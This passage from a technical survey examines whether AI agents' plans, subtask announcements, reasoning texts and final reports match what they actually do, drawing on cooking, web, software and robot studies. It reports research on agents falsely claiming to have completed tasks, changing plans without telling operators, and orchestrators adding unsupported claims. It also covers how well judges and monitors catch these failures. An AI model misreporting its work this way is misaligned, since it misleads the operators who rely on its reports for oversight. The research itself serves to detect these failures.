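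The remedy is to list the situations that matter to the operator before computing anything, and to report a score for each. But each score then rests on a small sample. A surrogate that is wrong 7% of the time would make no errors on 40 independent states about once in 18 attempts, so a perfect score on 40 states can't rule out a 7% error rate. The states aren't independent either. At five steps a second, a blockage that lasts two seconds produces ten nearly identical entries, so it is better to count blockages than steps.

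### From movements to subtasks

A fidelity score of this kind compares movements. To check a subtask explanation, the tester needs a log of which subtask the agent announced and when. The log must also record the state of the kitchen, so that the tester can determine when the subtask was complete without relying on the agent's own "done" signal. The tester can then check whether the agent finished the announced subtask before it began another and, if it announced several, whether it did them in that order.

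The order of subtasks matters as much as their completion. Suppose the agent announces that it will put an onion in the pot and then fetch a dish, but the log shows that it left the onion on a counter, fetched a dish, put the dish down, and went back for the onion. It completed both subtasks, so it would score 100% on completion alone. But a partner who heard the announcement and went to get a dish would have run into the agent at the dish dispenser.

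*Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) defines two measures of completion for web agents. The subgoal completion rate is the share of subgoals the agent achieves, and the plan completion rate is the share of plans in which it achieves every subgoal. No simple event marks the end of a subgoal like "filter by price", so a language model judges from the page and recent actions whether the agent has achieved it. This check works on live websites, but the model's mistakes add error to the results.

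### Plans that agents declare and plans they carry out

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (September 2026) tested whether language-model agents follow their own plans. It used three open-weight models and four benchmarks: 134 household chores in a text-based simulated home (ALFWorld), 1,341 website tasks from Mind2Web, 204 website tasks from WebArena, and 500 software repairs (SWE-bench Verified). The agent first wrote a plan, then worked in a loop known as ReAct, in which the model reasons, takes one action, reads the result and starts again. The plan remained in the model's input, but the program did not force the model to follow it.

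A rule-based verifier then compared the plan with the log. It removed text that did not call for any action and matched the remaining steps to recorded actions using rules specific to each benchmark. A run counted as keeping the plan only if every step had a match and the matches came in the declared order, though other actions could occur in between. For example, one agent planned to go to the countertop, take the pepper shaker, go to the drawer, open it and put the shaker in. It did these things in order and added a redundant move at the end, which did not count against it.

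The table gives the share of runs that kept the declared plan, averaged over three repetitions.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6-35B | Gemma-4-26B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4% | 23.7% | 21.5% |
| Mind2Web | 44.6% | 36.1% | 28.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4% | 23.5% | 12.1% |
| WebArena | 67.9% | 42.2% | 61.4% |

The range is about 12% to 68%. The paper's abstract gives 22–45%, which leaves out WebArena and Gemma's low result on software repairs.

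Longer plans failed much more often. On Mind2Web, Qwen kept 62.4% of its plans of up to three steps, 31.5% of those with four or five, 17.9% of those with six or seven, and 8.6% of those with eight to ten. This is partly because one missed step fails the whole plan. If the agent keeps each step with probability $p$, independently of the others, it keeps a plan of $n$ steps with probability $p^n$. The 31.5% figure for plans of about 4.5 steps corresponds to a $p$ of about 0.77, which implies rates of 19% at 6.5 steps and 10% at nine, close to those observed. Qwen was therefore about as reliable on each step of a long plan as on each step of a short one, but long plans would have misled an operator who relied on the whole plan far more often.

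That explanation doesn't fully account for the results on the household chores. Gemma kept 49.6% of plans with four or five steps but only 4.8% of plans with six or seven, where the same calculation predicts 36%. Either longer plans were harder for it to follow, or the chores that needed them were harder to do as planned.

The agents could also declare a hierarchical plan, which divides the task into subgoals and the subgoals into smaller steps, but they rarely kept to these plans. On Mind2Web they kept to between 14.5% and 22.6% of them, compared with 51.0% to 69.8% of plans declared as a simple sequence. The hierarchical plans were also much longer. DeepSeek's averaged 9.8 steps, compared with 4.1 for its sequential plans. We therefore can't tell from these figures how much of the difference is due to hierarchy and how much to length.

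To check the verifier, two people independently judged 100 of the household runs. They agreed on 71% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance and is 1 when two judges always agree, was 0.35 between the two people, and 0.31 and 0.34 between the verifier and each of them. The researchers point out that the verifier disagrees with people about as much as people disagree with each other. This much disagreement suggests that "the agent kept its plan" has no sharp meaning when the plan is free text. In one run, the agent planned to carry a pillow to the sofa and then return for a second one, but it tried to pick up both on its first visit and ended up carrying them over one at a time. People could reasonably disagree about whether it kept its plan. Small differences in the table, such as the one between 27.4% and 23.7%, therefore mean little, but the fall from short plans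 to long ones is too large to blame on noisy judgements.

### What a program can guarantee

The same researchers built a version in which the agent doesn't have to keep track of its plan. The model declares one of four kinds of plan, and a *router*, a fixed piece of code, passes the task to a program written for that kind. For a hierarchical plan, the program hands the subgoals to workers one after another in the declared order. The researchers did not apply the verifier to these runs, because the program's record of the subgoals it handed out establishes the order.

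This guarantees that the agent attempts the steps in order, but not that a worker completes the step it receives or that the agent reaches the end of the plan. With hierarchical plans, agents completed 79% to 85% of the steps in the household chores and finished the whole plan in 30% to 41% of tasks. In software repairs, DeepSeek's hierarchical plans averaged 13.65 steps, of which it completed about two, and it finished the whole plan in 0.5% of tasks. Yet the same set-up repaired 44.2% of the programs, more than any other kind of plan with that model. In nearly all of its successes, then, the agent solved the problem with most of the plan still undone, so an operator who used the plan to track progress would have thought the work had barely begun.

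The program for sequential plans reached 100% completion on the same repairs. But it rewrites the rest of the plan after each step, which may be why the numbers of planned and completed steps were identical. If an agent can revise its plan up to the last moment, the final version can easily match what it did. To find out whether operators could rely on the plan, a tester has to compare the log with the version the operators saw at the time.

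### When leaving the plan is sensible

One objection to these comparisons is that a good agent should abandon a bad plan. If it intends to take a tomato from the fridge and there is none, it should look on the countertop. A plan that reads well is not necessarily worth sticking to, either. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* compared a language model's ratings of the household plans with the agents' success and found a correlation never stronger than 0.181.

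Departing from a plan is a fault only when the agent doesn't announce the change. In an invented example of 100 runs, an agent keeps its plan in 30, announces a new plan before acting on it in 50, and departs without notice in 20. A verifier that counts every departure as a failure would report that the agent kept its plan in only 30 runs, but the operator was misled about the plan in only 20.

The percentages in the table above use the strict measure, so some of the failures were probably sensible, and the agent may have announced some of them. The table therefore doesn't show how often the agent changed its plan without telling the operator. A tester with access to the logs could measure this directly by counting the steps between the first action that departs from the plan and the message that mentions the change. For the cooking agent, a one-second delay in announcing a change might be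 harmless if the partner is across the room but cause a collision if the partner is at the same counter.

### False reports of completion

People who delegate long jobs to an agent often read only its final report. Xu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *MCAIR*, compare this report with the log by asking two yes-or-no questions. $\phi_{\text{exec}}$ is 1 if the log supports the conclusion that the agent completed the task as instructed, and $\phi_{\text{report}}$ is 1 if the report claims or strongly implies that it did. The report is false when

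$$\phi_{\text{exec}} < \phi_{\text{report}}.$$

An agent that could not open a required file and used a web search instead counts as faithful only if it admits this in its report. Xu and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a log can show that a report doesn't match the agent's actions, but not that the agent intended to mislead. They leave aside the opposite mistake, in which an agent completes a task but fails to report it. That mistake matters for a cooking agent, because its partner might add a fourth onion to a pot that is already full.

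To make the first question easy to answer, the researchers used many tasks that could not be done as instructed, for example because the file was unreadable or the download failed. Any claim of success on such a task is false. With a neutral prompt, one small model, Gemma3-12B, made false claims in 57.9% of its test runs and another, Qwen3-8B, in 73.6%. A prompt that asked for honesty about failures lowered these rates to 37.7% and 33.1%. A prompt that urged the agent not to give up raised Qwen's rate to 80.9%. These results show that a few words in the instructions can more than double the rate of false claims, but they don't indicate how often agents make false reports in everyday use, because the researchers set up obstacles on purpose and both models are far weaker than current commercial agents.

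Seeing the full log does not always help a judge detect false reports. Xu and colleagues gave two language-model judges either the final report alone, the report with the last 30% of the log, or the report with the full log. They measured performance by AUC, the chance that a judge gives a randomly chosen false report a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen faithful one, where guessing yields 0.5. The judges scored between 0.76 and 0.80 with the report alone and between 0.72 and 0.84 with the full log. On Qwen3-8B's runs, one judge did worse with the full log than with the report alone. The researchers suspect that tool errors and abandoned drafts early in the log distract the judge. A classifier that read the agents' internal activity did better, scoring 0.91 to 0.93. Both judges are now older models, and stronger ones may make better use of a full log.

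### Errors that enter as findings move upward

When an orchestrating model delegates work to subagents, its report is based on summaries of summaries. A mistake in the report could have started at any level, and checking the report against the original sources would reveal the mistake but not where it started. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces such mistakes in "deep research" systems, which search the web and write long reports with citations. In these systems, a searcher condenses web pages, a researcher turns the results into notes, and an orchestrator writes the report.

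Their method tests each agent only against the input that agent received. It takes a sentence the agent wrote and looks for supporting passages in that input. If the passages don't fully support the sentence, the agent has made something up. If they do, the method checks whether the supporting passages had citations and whether the agent kept them. An agent that faithfully repeats a subagent's mistake passes the test, so the method can trace a faulty sentence back through the supporting passages to the agent that introduced the fault. Human annotators independently labelled 50 sentences, and the method's labels matched theirs for 76%.

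In a system called AI-Q, short extracts that the searcher copied from a single page were faulty in 3.8% of cases, while its summaries of all the pages returned for a query were faulty in 62.0%. The researcher's notes were faulty in 70.8% of sampled sentences and the orchestrator's text in 30.9%. In the other two systems, summaries of one document were also mostly sound, and texts that combined several were faulty more often.

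The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports. This is compatible with the earlier result for the researcher because much of what a subagent writes never reaches the final report. Roughly 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, meaning statements that its input did not support. The rest were citation errors, where the statement may well have been correct. Hirsch and colleagues then told the orchestrator to avoid uncited material and gave it raw extracts instead of the researcher's notes. The share of claims supported by their citations rose by 5%.

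Someone who supervises a team of agents has reason to check the top-level account separately, even when the subagents' work is sound. An orchestrator might report that "the tests passed after the fix" when a subagent wrote that most of the tests passed. Catching this requires a log of what each agent received as well as what it wrote.

### Comparison with subgoals that people wrote

Researchers sometimes score an agent's subtasks against a list written by people. Aghzal and colleagues did this for 104 web tasks. They derived the human plans from steps that experts had marked as essential, and used a language model to compare them with the agent's plans. When the agent wrote in plain English, 60.6% of the human subtasks had a direct counterpart in its plan. The figure was 67.7% when it used PDDL, a formal language that states the conditions and effects of each step. Most of the remaining human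 subtasks were present but split into smaller ones. The plain-English plans averaged 5.51 subtasks, compared with 3.04 in the human plans.

These numbers measure plausibility rather than faithfulness, because the calculation doesn't use the agent's behaviour. For example, one human step specified Audi cars made between 1992 and 2015, while the agent's plan specified cars from before 2015, which the comparison marks as a partial match. But if the agent then set the filter to "before 2015", its plan accurately described what it did, and an operator who read the plan could have spotted the missing lower limit.

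The results after replanning support the same conclusion. When the agent got stuck, it could revise its plan once using what it had learned from the website. Aghzal and colleagues report that this substantially improved both subgoal completion and task success, even though the share of direct matches with the human plans fell from 60.6% to 56.1% in plain English and from 67.7% to 59.0% in PDDL. Comparison with human subgoals is still useful for finding plans that people will struggle to follow, such as those that divide everything into tiny steps.

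### When the scene explains both

Even a perfect match between announced subtasks and recorded behaviour does not show that the subtasks caused the behaviour. Suppose the cooking agent is holding an onion beside a pot with room in it. The scene alone could lead its manager to pick "place onion in pot" and its worker to place the onion, so the log would show agreement even if the worker ignored the subtask.

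A robot could learn to describe a scene well and to act well in it with little connection between its descriptions and its actions. This is a realistic worry for a robot such as CoTinyVLA, which learned its text and movements from separate sources but bases both on the same camera images.

To find out whether the subtask affects the agent's movements, the tester has to set the subtask by hand while keeping everything else in the kitchen the same. More logged data would not settle the question. A tester could search the log for moments when the kitchen looked the same but the subtask differed, and check whether the movements differed too. However, there will be few such moments if the manager nearly always picks the same subtask in the same situation. Where they do occur, something missing from the log, such as what the agent remembers from a few seconds earlier, may have changed both the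 subtask and the movement.

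## Changing the subtask or the explanation and watching the behaviour

In one intervention test, the experimenter sets the subtask by hand and leaves the kitchen unchanged. If the subtask drives the worker's movements, changing it should make the worker move differently and complete the new subtask.

### The subtask swap, step by step

Suppose the cooking agent is holding an onion, the pot has room, and the manager has just picked "place onion in pot".

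1. Save the complete state of the game, including anything the agent remembers.
2. Restore the state and run the worker with the original subtask. Repeat this with several random seeds, the numbers that settle any chance choices. These no-change reruns show how much the behaviour varies by itself.
3. Restore the state again and replace the subtask with another that is possible at that moment, such as "leave onion on counter". Hold the new subtask in place so that the manager can't overrule it.
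4. Compare the worker's action probabilities under the two subtasks, for instance by their Hellinger distance.
5. Let the worker run for another 20 steps or so, and check in the kitchen which subtask it completed.
6. Repeat this for many saved states and many pairs of subtasks.

Holding the subtask in place matters for HA2 because its manager picks a subtask five times a second. Without the hold, the manager would restore its own choice almost at once, and the test would show very little. The tester also has to change the map layer that marks where the subtask can end, because HA2's worker receives its subtask through that layer. Editing only the message on the operator's screen would not change the worker's input.

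In an invented example with 100 saved states, the worker given the original subtask puts the onion in the pot in 94 states and on a counter in 1. After the swap, it leaves the onion on a counter in 70, still puts it in the pot in 20, and does neither in 10. The swap raised completion of the new subtask by 69 percentage points, but in a fifth of the states the worker did what one would expect from the scene alone. Those 20 states may have something in common that an operator would want to know about, such as the agent already standing at the pot.

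A change in movement proves little, so it is important to check which subtask the worker completes. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) describes robot policies that respond to changes in an instruction's wording and track objects in the scene, but fail to combine the two, so they pick the wrong action. If the behaviour doesn't change, the result is also ambiguous, because the worker may have learned nearly identical behaviour for both subtasks, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls "option collapse".

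A flat agent has no subtask to replace, but a tester can sometimes edit its internal activity instead. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, the researchers knew what to edit in a Sokoban agent because simple classifiers could decode from this activity the direction in which the agent would next push a box off each square of the board.

### Workers that ignore their goal

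Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, ran a test of this kind on a robot hierarchy adapted from π0.5. A planner writes a series of waypoints, each made up of a target position for the arm, a gripper setting and a duration. An executor turns each waypoint into movements, but it also receives the camera images and the user's instruction. Its movements depend partly on random noise $\epsilon$, so the researchers measured the effect of changing the target $q$ by $\delta$ against the effect of drawing fresh noise $\epsilon'$:

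$$S(\delta) = \frac{\text{median}\,\lVert \pi_L(q+\delta;\epsilon) - \pi_L(q;\epsilon)\rVert}{\text{median}\,\lVert \pi_L(q;\epsilon') - \pi_L(q;\epsilon)\rVert}.$$

Here $\pi_L$ is the executor, and the bars give the size of the difference between two runs of movements. The denominator is that difference for a rerun with nothing changed. When $S = 1$, a new target changes the arm's movements no more than an ordinary rerun does.

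The researchers erased the target by setting it to the arm's current position. This changed the movements only 0.6% as much as fresh noise did. They also measured *utility*, the success rate with the target intact minus the success rate with it erased. On a set of long tasks, utility was zero, although the robot succeeded more than 90% of the time. The executor did respond to the duration. An operator watching the waypoints would probably have seen the arm go roughly where the display indicated, because the planner and executor worked from the same images. But correcting a waypoint would not have changed where the arm went.

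Xie and colleagues suggest that training gives an executor little incentive to use its target if each scene comes with only one. They fed the target into every layer of the executor and added noise to it during training to discourage shortcuts. After these changes, success on the long tasks rose from 91.0% to 96.2%, and erasing the target now reduced success by 7.4 points. They warn against relying on $S$ alone, because an executor can be extremely sensitive to its target and still fail the task. They built the original hierarchy for this experiment, so the result shows that an executor can perform well while ignoring its target, but not how common this is.

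Robots can disregard words in the same way. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave robot policies new instructions in familiar scenes from LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. Each new task was possible in the scene, but the policy had been trained on a different one there. π0.5 completed the new task in 13.2% of trials and the old one in 60.9%. Another policy, OpenVLA-OFT, completed the new task in 0.4% and the old one in 78.6%. Lack of training could partly explain the low success on new tasks, but it doesn't explain why the policies so often completed old tasks that nobody had asked for. Removing the object used in the old task doubled average success on one group of new tasks, from 20% to 40%.

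These instructions came from a user rather than a manager, but executors in hierarchical robots often receive their subtasks as sentences too. Fang and colleagues also ran ordinary LIBERO tasks with no instruction. OpenVLA-OFT still succeeded 69.1% of the time and π0.5 51.7%. On LIBERO-Goal, however, whose ten tasks share a single scene, both succeeded only about 10% of the time, roughly what a policy would score by picking a task at random.

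Other researchers have found much the same. In *LangForce* (2026), a policy trained without instructions succeeded in 44.6% of trials on 24 household tasks, compared with 47.8% for one trained with them. In *LIBERO-PRO* (2025), a robot that received the instruction "fdsgfdsgsd" still put the salad dressing in the basket, as it had in training. A message such as "I am picking up the salad dressing" would have been correct in that trial but would not have explained why the robot did it.

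### Removing what the explanation calls critical

Some explanations identify the inputs or moments that mattered most, rather than naming a subtask. Researchers usually test them by *perturbation fidelity*. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes this as disrupting a fixed number of the items marked as critical and measuring how much reward the agent loses. A larger loss means a higher score. Researchers can also disrupt the items marked as unimportant, which should reduce the reward only slightly. Perturbation fidelity differs from the fidelity score, which counts matching actions.

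Suppose an explanation of the cooking agent marks ten of its subtask choices in a game as critical. In an invented example, the agent normally earns 200 points. It earns 120 if the tester replaces those ten choices with random feasible ones, and 180 if the tester replaces ten that the explanation marked as unimportant. But if replacing ten choices picked at random lowers the score by 60, most of the 80-point loss comes from disrupting the agent at all, and the explanation has identified the critical moments only a little better than chance. Even a clear result shows only that those choices mattered to the score, and the manager may have made them for different reasons from the ones in the explanation.

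The method began with work on Atari games. Cheng and colleagues describe how Greydanus and others altered small parts of the screen in 2018 and recorded how much the agent's policy changed, which gave them a *saliency map*, a picture of the pixels that mattered. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2020) changed the game itself to test claims about strategy based on such maps, such as that the agent is watching the ball or has noticed the gap in the wall. They concluded that the maps are "exploratory, not explanatory". A saliency map can suggest a hypothesis about the agent, but testing it requires changing the object in the game.

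Another check randomises the agent's weights while keeping the situation the same, to see whether the explanation changes. In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) applied a version by Adebayo and others to heatmaps meant to show how a network detects lesions in synthetic mammograms. They recommend also checking the network's accuracy, since a heatmap may change even when the network's decisions do not.

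With a hierarchical agent, the result depends on which level's weights the tester randomises. If the manager's weights are random, a direct readout of the manager will start to show odd subtasks. A language model that bases its explanation mostly on the look of the kitchen may still produce "I am putting the onion in the pot", which would show that the explanation depends little on the manager's choice. If only the worker's weights are random, even a perfect readout of the manager stays the same while the agent acts erratically. The readout is still correct about the manager's choice, but the operator can no longer use it to predict what the agent will do. Passing the check is only weak evidence that an explanation is faithful, because an explanation can depend on the weights and still be wrong.

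### Correcting a driving policy's reasoning

Some vision-language-action models write a few sentences of reasoning before each run of movements. The text typically contains a subtask and a reason for it, so researchers can edit the text and see whether the movements change to match. In *When Reasoning Helps Action*, Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a separate model to predict, while a policy was still writing, whether the finished text would be correct. When it predicted errors, their method steered the policy towards better next words. They did not change the policy's weights, so any change in its behaviour had to come through the text.

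They first applied this to Alpamayo 1.5, a driving policy. In one scene, the car was approaching a yellow left-turn arrow, but the policy's reasoning mentioned the green light for traffic going straight and called for acceleration. When the researchers replaced this with reasoning that called for a stop at the arrow, the planned path slowed towards a stop. For the best of six attempts, the path's average distance from the reference path fell from 8.83 metres to 2.02 metres.

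A language-model judge rated 75.9% of the policy's reasoning texts as correct without steering and 90.0% with it. In a driving simulator, steering reduced the collision rate from 15.3% to 10.7% on the 300 hardest clips, where the unsteered car had strayed more than 30 metres from the reference path. Across all 888 clips, the rate fell only from 16.2% to 15.3%, which could be chance. A simpler method, which picked the best of four finished texts, raised correctness to 85.9% but left the collision rate on the hard clips at 15.3%.

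The researchers also checked whether the car braked when its text called for braking. On the hard clips, steering increased the number of braking statements from 2,701 to 6,066, and the total reduction in speed after them from 8.4 to 24.0 metres per second. The car therefore slowed about 27% more per statement. Slowing down after a braking statement is weak evidence by itself, because both may be responses to the same red light. Comparing steered and unsteered runs gives better evidence, because the clips and the policy were the same.

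### Two results for the same robot

The same method had much less effect on DeepThinkVLA, which controls a robot arm and writes new reasoning before every ten movements. Steering improved the accuracy of its claims about whether it was holding an object (from 69.3% to 90.2%) and about what to do next (from 68.8% to 85.9%), but its success rate over 1,509 episodes went from 78.9% to 78.3%. The text had some influence, because 145 episodes ended differently, but 68 of these changed from failure to success and 77 from success to failure.

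Karnik and colleagues checked whether a robot's gripper moved as its text stated. About four in five of the texts mentioned an intention to grasp or release something. In the ten movements that followed, the gripper moved the stated way in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9%, and barely moved in 76.1%. The last figure may overstate the mismatch, because the researchers found the intentions by searching for keywords, and a robot that is still travelling towards an object, or already holding it, doesn't need to move its fingers yet. The movements in the opposite direction are harder to explain this way.

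They then replaced the robot's text in 100 episodes.

| Text supplied to the robot | Task success | Gripper commands that differed from the original run |
|---|---|---|
| Its own reasoning | 86% | – |
| Corrected reasoning | 89% | 19.1% |
| Claims about its grasp inverted | 87% | 26.7% |
| Object identities changed | 87% | 25.8% |
| Spatial claims inverted | 88% | 24.2% |
| Stated actions inverted | 91% | 18.8% |
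| Gibberish | 90% | 22.2% |
| No reasoning | 91% | 18.6% |

With 100 episodes, the test could have missed effects of up to about 10 points. It does show that the robot doesn't simply carry out its stated actions, because if it did, changing "grasp" to "release" throughout would have made it perform far worse.

In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) got a very different result from DeepThinkVLA a few months earlier. They used the ten tasks of LIBERO-Goal and replaced every object name in the user's instruction, the robot's reasoning, or both, so that "turn on the stove" might become "turn on the cream cheese box". They ran 600 episodes of each combination.

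| Instruction | Reasoning | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Written from the correct instruction | 97.3% |
| Correct | Object names replaced | 76.5% |
| Object names replaced | Written from the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Object names replaced | Written from the correct instruction | 59.3% |

Performance fell by 20.8 points when the reasoning contained wrong names, even though the instruction was correct. For the last row, the researchers had the policy write its reasoning from the correct instruction and the current image, then supplied that text alongside the wrong instruction. This recovered 47.8 of the 85.8 points lost to the wrong instruction. All ten tasks improved, by 10.0 to 86.7 points. Supplying the reasoning would have made no difference if it had only repeated what the robot could see.

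Before running this condition, Trinh and colleagues predicted that correct reasoning would leave success only 5 to 15 points below normal. The shortfall was 38.0 points, so the instruction also seems to affect the movements directly, though some of the shortfall may come from giving the robot two contradictory texts.

One way to reconcile the studies is that DeepThinkVLA's behaviour depends on the object names in its reasoning but mostly not on the actions stated there. This fits some of the evidence. In Trinh and colleagues' earlier runs, replacing object names did more harm than shuffling the sentences, reversing direction words or inserting random tokens. They also examined five episodes of the stove task with altered reasoning. In two, the text named cream cheese, which was on the table, and the robot went for the cream cheese and failed the task. In the other three, the text named objects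 that weren't there, and the robot turned on the stove.

But Karnik and colleagues also changed object identities, and success stayed at 87%. The margin of error on that comparison runs from a 5-point loss to a 7-point gain, which rules out a 20-point loss. A better explanation is that the two studies used different tasks. In LIBERO-Goal, all ten tasks share a scene, so only the instruction identifies which one the robot should do. In the other LIBERO suites, the scene reveals much more about the task, and Trinh and colleagues found that wrong names lowered success there by only 3.2 to 6.2 points, compared with 19.3 for LIBERO-Goal in the same set of runs. Karnik and colleagues drew their tasks from LIBERO-Plus, which adds new textures, lighting and distracting objects to all four suites.

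So the robot seems to rely on the object names in its reasoning much more when the scene doesn't determine the goal than when it does. We don't know whether it also uses the stated actions in those cases, because nobody has inverted them on LIBERO-Goal alone. The 47.8-point recovery doesn't show this either, since the researchers restored the whole text, including the actions and locations as well as the names.

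Other robots depend on their text to different degrees. Trinh and colleagues cite a test of GraspVLA in which the reasoning was for one task and the instruction was for another. The robot did the task in its reasoning 94.2% of the time and never did the instructed task. They also report that corrupting or emptying CoTinyVLA's plan lowers its success, which suggests that its movements depend on its text. In an older system, Embodied Chain-of-Thought, rewriting the reasoning based on human feedback raised success on the hardest tasks from 32% to 80%.

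### Reasoning that helps and reasoning that is faithful

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) call reasoning *functional* if it improves a robot's performance and *faithful* if it reflects the process that produces the action. Reasoning can have one property without the other. DeepThinkVLA's wrong object names, for example, influenced its actions but harmed its performance, while a text might help a model for reasons unrelated to its content.

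One study compared two versions of Alpamayo, from before and after reinforcement learning, on 200 driving scenes. The later version often planned more accurate paths even when an annotator judged its reasoning equal or worse. The link between better driving and better reasoning was weak and inconclusive.

They then trained their own planner with an extra reward for consistency. A critic model checked whether the description matched the scene, whether the justification followed from the description, and so on down to the planned path. On test scenes from Germany, 61.4% of this planner's outputs passed every check, compared with 43.4% for a planner rewarded only for accurate paths. Its path error was about 4% larger. Foutter and colleagues show that passing such checks is necessary for a policy to be faithful but not sufficient, because a policy could write consistent text and compute its movements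 without using that text.

To get closer to a causal test, they used an image generator to add hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. Their planner's path responded appropriately in 31.8% of scenes and its reasoning in 18.2%, so in at least 13.6% of scenes the car reacted to something its text didn't properly address. The path and reasoning both responded, and in matching ways, in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. They describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but it amounts to about five scenes against three. The test also changes the image rather than the text, so a matching response could mean either that the text guided the path or that the text and path each responded to the hazard.

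### Removing a language agent's plan

The same question arises for software agents that declare a plan and then work through a task. They often depart from these plans, as the comparisons with logs showed, and one possible reason is that the plan soon stops affecting the model. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, studied this in 80 of the household chores in ALFWorld. They asked the agent for a step-by-step plan before its second action and recorded the rest of the run. Then they replayed the same actions and observations with the request and the plan deleted. Just before each action, they compared the model's internal activity in the two versions:

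$$\text{contrast} = 1 - \cos(h_{\text{with plan}},\, h_{\text{without plan}}),$$

where each $h$ is a long list of numbers that describes the activity in one layer, and the cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction.

For Llama-3.1-70B, the average contrast was 0.453 at the first action after the plan and 0.110 at the second. The drop was even steeper for a smaller Llama model. Before the plan, the contrast was almost zero, which confirms that replaying the run did not itself disturb the model. For Qwen3-32B, however, the contrast grew over time, to about 0.13.

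Llama's later thoughts repeat parts of its plan, and Mehta and Datta kept those thoughts in both versions, so the "plan-free" replay contained some of the plan by the second action. The result therefore doesn't show that Llama forgot its plan after one action. The two histories also differ in length, which could affect the contrast whatever the plan contained. The researchers discarded the action that the model produced without its plan, so the study doesn't show whether the agent would have done anything differently. Comparing the actions produced with and without the plan would be a simple addition, and that comparison matters most to an operator.

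In a separate test, the agent ran with a shortened memory. It completed 56.7% of runs with its full history, 22.0% with only the system prompt and the last four messages, and 20.7% when it also kept the plan. Keeping the plan evidently didn't make up for losing the rest of the history. Because the shortened histories lacked much besides the plan, the test doesn't cleanly measure the plan's influence.

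### Inputs unlike anything in training

A common objection to all these tests is that edited inputs are unlike anything the agent was trained on. A robot given the sentence "turn the knob on the cream cheese" may fail because the input is strange, not because the robot normally relies on its reasoning. The objection is weakest for agents like HA2, whose worker was trained on every subtask on a fixed list, so a swapped subtask is still a familiar input. The combination of subtask and situation may be new if the manager never picks that subtask in that situation, but the tester can restrict the swaps to combinations that occur in the logs.

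One control for free text is gibberish, which is very strange input with no meaning to follow. If a meaningful edit changes behaviour no more than gibberish does, the edit's meaning probably isn't responsible. The gripper results for DeepThinkVLA appear to follow this pattern, since gibberish changed 22.2% of commands and the meaningful inversions changed between 18.8% and 26.7%. By contrast, Trinh and colleagues found that fluent text with the wrong objects did more harm than random tokens, which strangeness alone would not explain.

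*Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) made similar edits to the instructions of four robot policies. Random sentences lowered success more than replaced nouns did, but this could be due to either their meaning or their oddness. Among the replaced nouns, naming another visible object shifted the predicted movements more than naming an object absent from the scene. The absent object is the odder of the two, so the policies were apparently responding to what the noun referred to.

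A second control is to remove the agent's original text and reinsert it unchanged. If behaviour changes, the editing procedure itself is affecting it. Trinh and colleagues needed this control because their procedure accidentally doubled the markers around the reasoning. They tried it at one moment of one task, where it changed the first movement by at most 0.024, about a quarter of that movement's largest spatial component. This is not negligible, and they did not measure the effect over whole episodes, so the procedure may have altered the size of both the 20.8-point loss and the 47.8-point recovery.

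Confusion is much less likely to have produced the recovery. Confusing inputs generally make a robot perform worse, but here an unusual combination of texts made it better at the original task, which now appeared only in the supplied reasoning. For the same reason, a subtask swap is most convincing when the agent goes on to complete the new subtask. A confused agent may fail to put an onion in the pot, but it will rarely place the onion on the counter the tester had in mind.

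The third control is a paraphrase, which should leave behaviour unchanged because the meaning is the same. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* reports that robot policies often cope with reworded instructions. Neither study of DeepThinkVLA reworded the reasoning, and Mehta and Datta list paraphrased plans among the controls still missing from their own work. Operators will correct a robot's reasoning in their own words, so even the 47.8-point recovery, which used text the robot had written itself, may overstate what their corrections would achieve.

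## Experiments in which people predict the agent

A subtask explanation can be faithful without helping an operator predict the agent. Researchers can check whether it helps with a forward prediction test, in which participants see a situation and predict the agent's next action or its goal. If participants who received the explanation predict correctly more often than those who didn't, the explanation was useful for prediction.

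### What people can predict

Gyevnar and Towers compare four kinds of prediction, which the table applies to the cooking agent.

| What people predict | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Next action | Will it step left or step up? | Often easy to guess, and one step reveals little about a long task |
| Next subtask | Will it fetch an onion or a dish? | Most agents have no recorded subtask to mark answers against |
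| Overall goal | Is it trying to serve soup or to keep the pots full? | Researchers have to train a separate agent for each goal |
| What would change its choice | Would it still fetch an onion if its partner held one? | Finding the smallest change that works takes a lot of computation |

Predictions of the next action are the easiest to score, because the researcher only has to look up what the agent does in each situation. But an agent may take thousands of actions to reach its goal, and Gyevnar and Towers doubt that predicting one of them has much practical value. In a kitchen, for example, the agent's partner rarely cares whether its next step is left or up. Researchers can make the test harder by asking people to predict the next several actions, or the action the agent rates worst.

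To test whether people can identify an agent's overall goal, researchers train several agents in the same environment with different rewards. Participants then choose one agent's goal from a list, which can include goals that seem irrational. The researchers know the correct answer because they chose the reward.

Questions about what would change the agent's choice are called counterfactual. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a common counterfactual test for language models, in which people see an input, the model's output and an explanation, and then predict the output for an altered input. Participants can also look for the change themselves. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), 13 graduate students looked for the event that made a simulated car switch from normal driving to a different policy, such as trying to hit other cars. Operators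 do something similar when they investigate a fault. Eight students used an interactive explanation system and five used a summary of the agent's behaviour, so the groups were too small for a firm comparison.

### Decisions that are easy to guess

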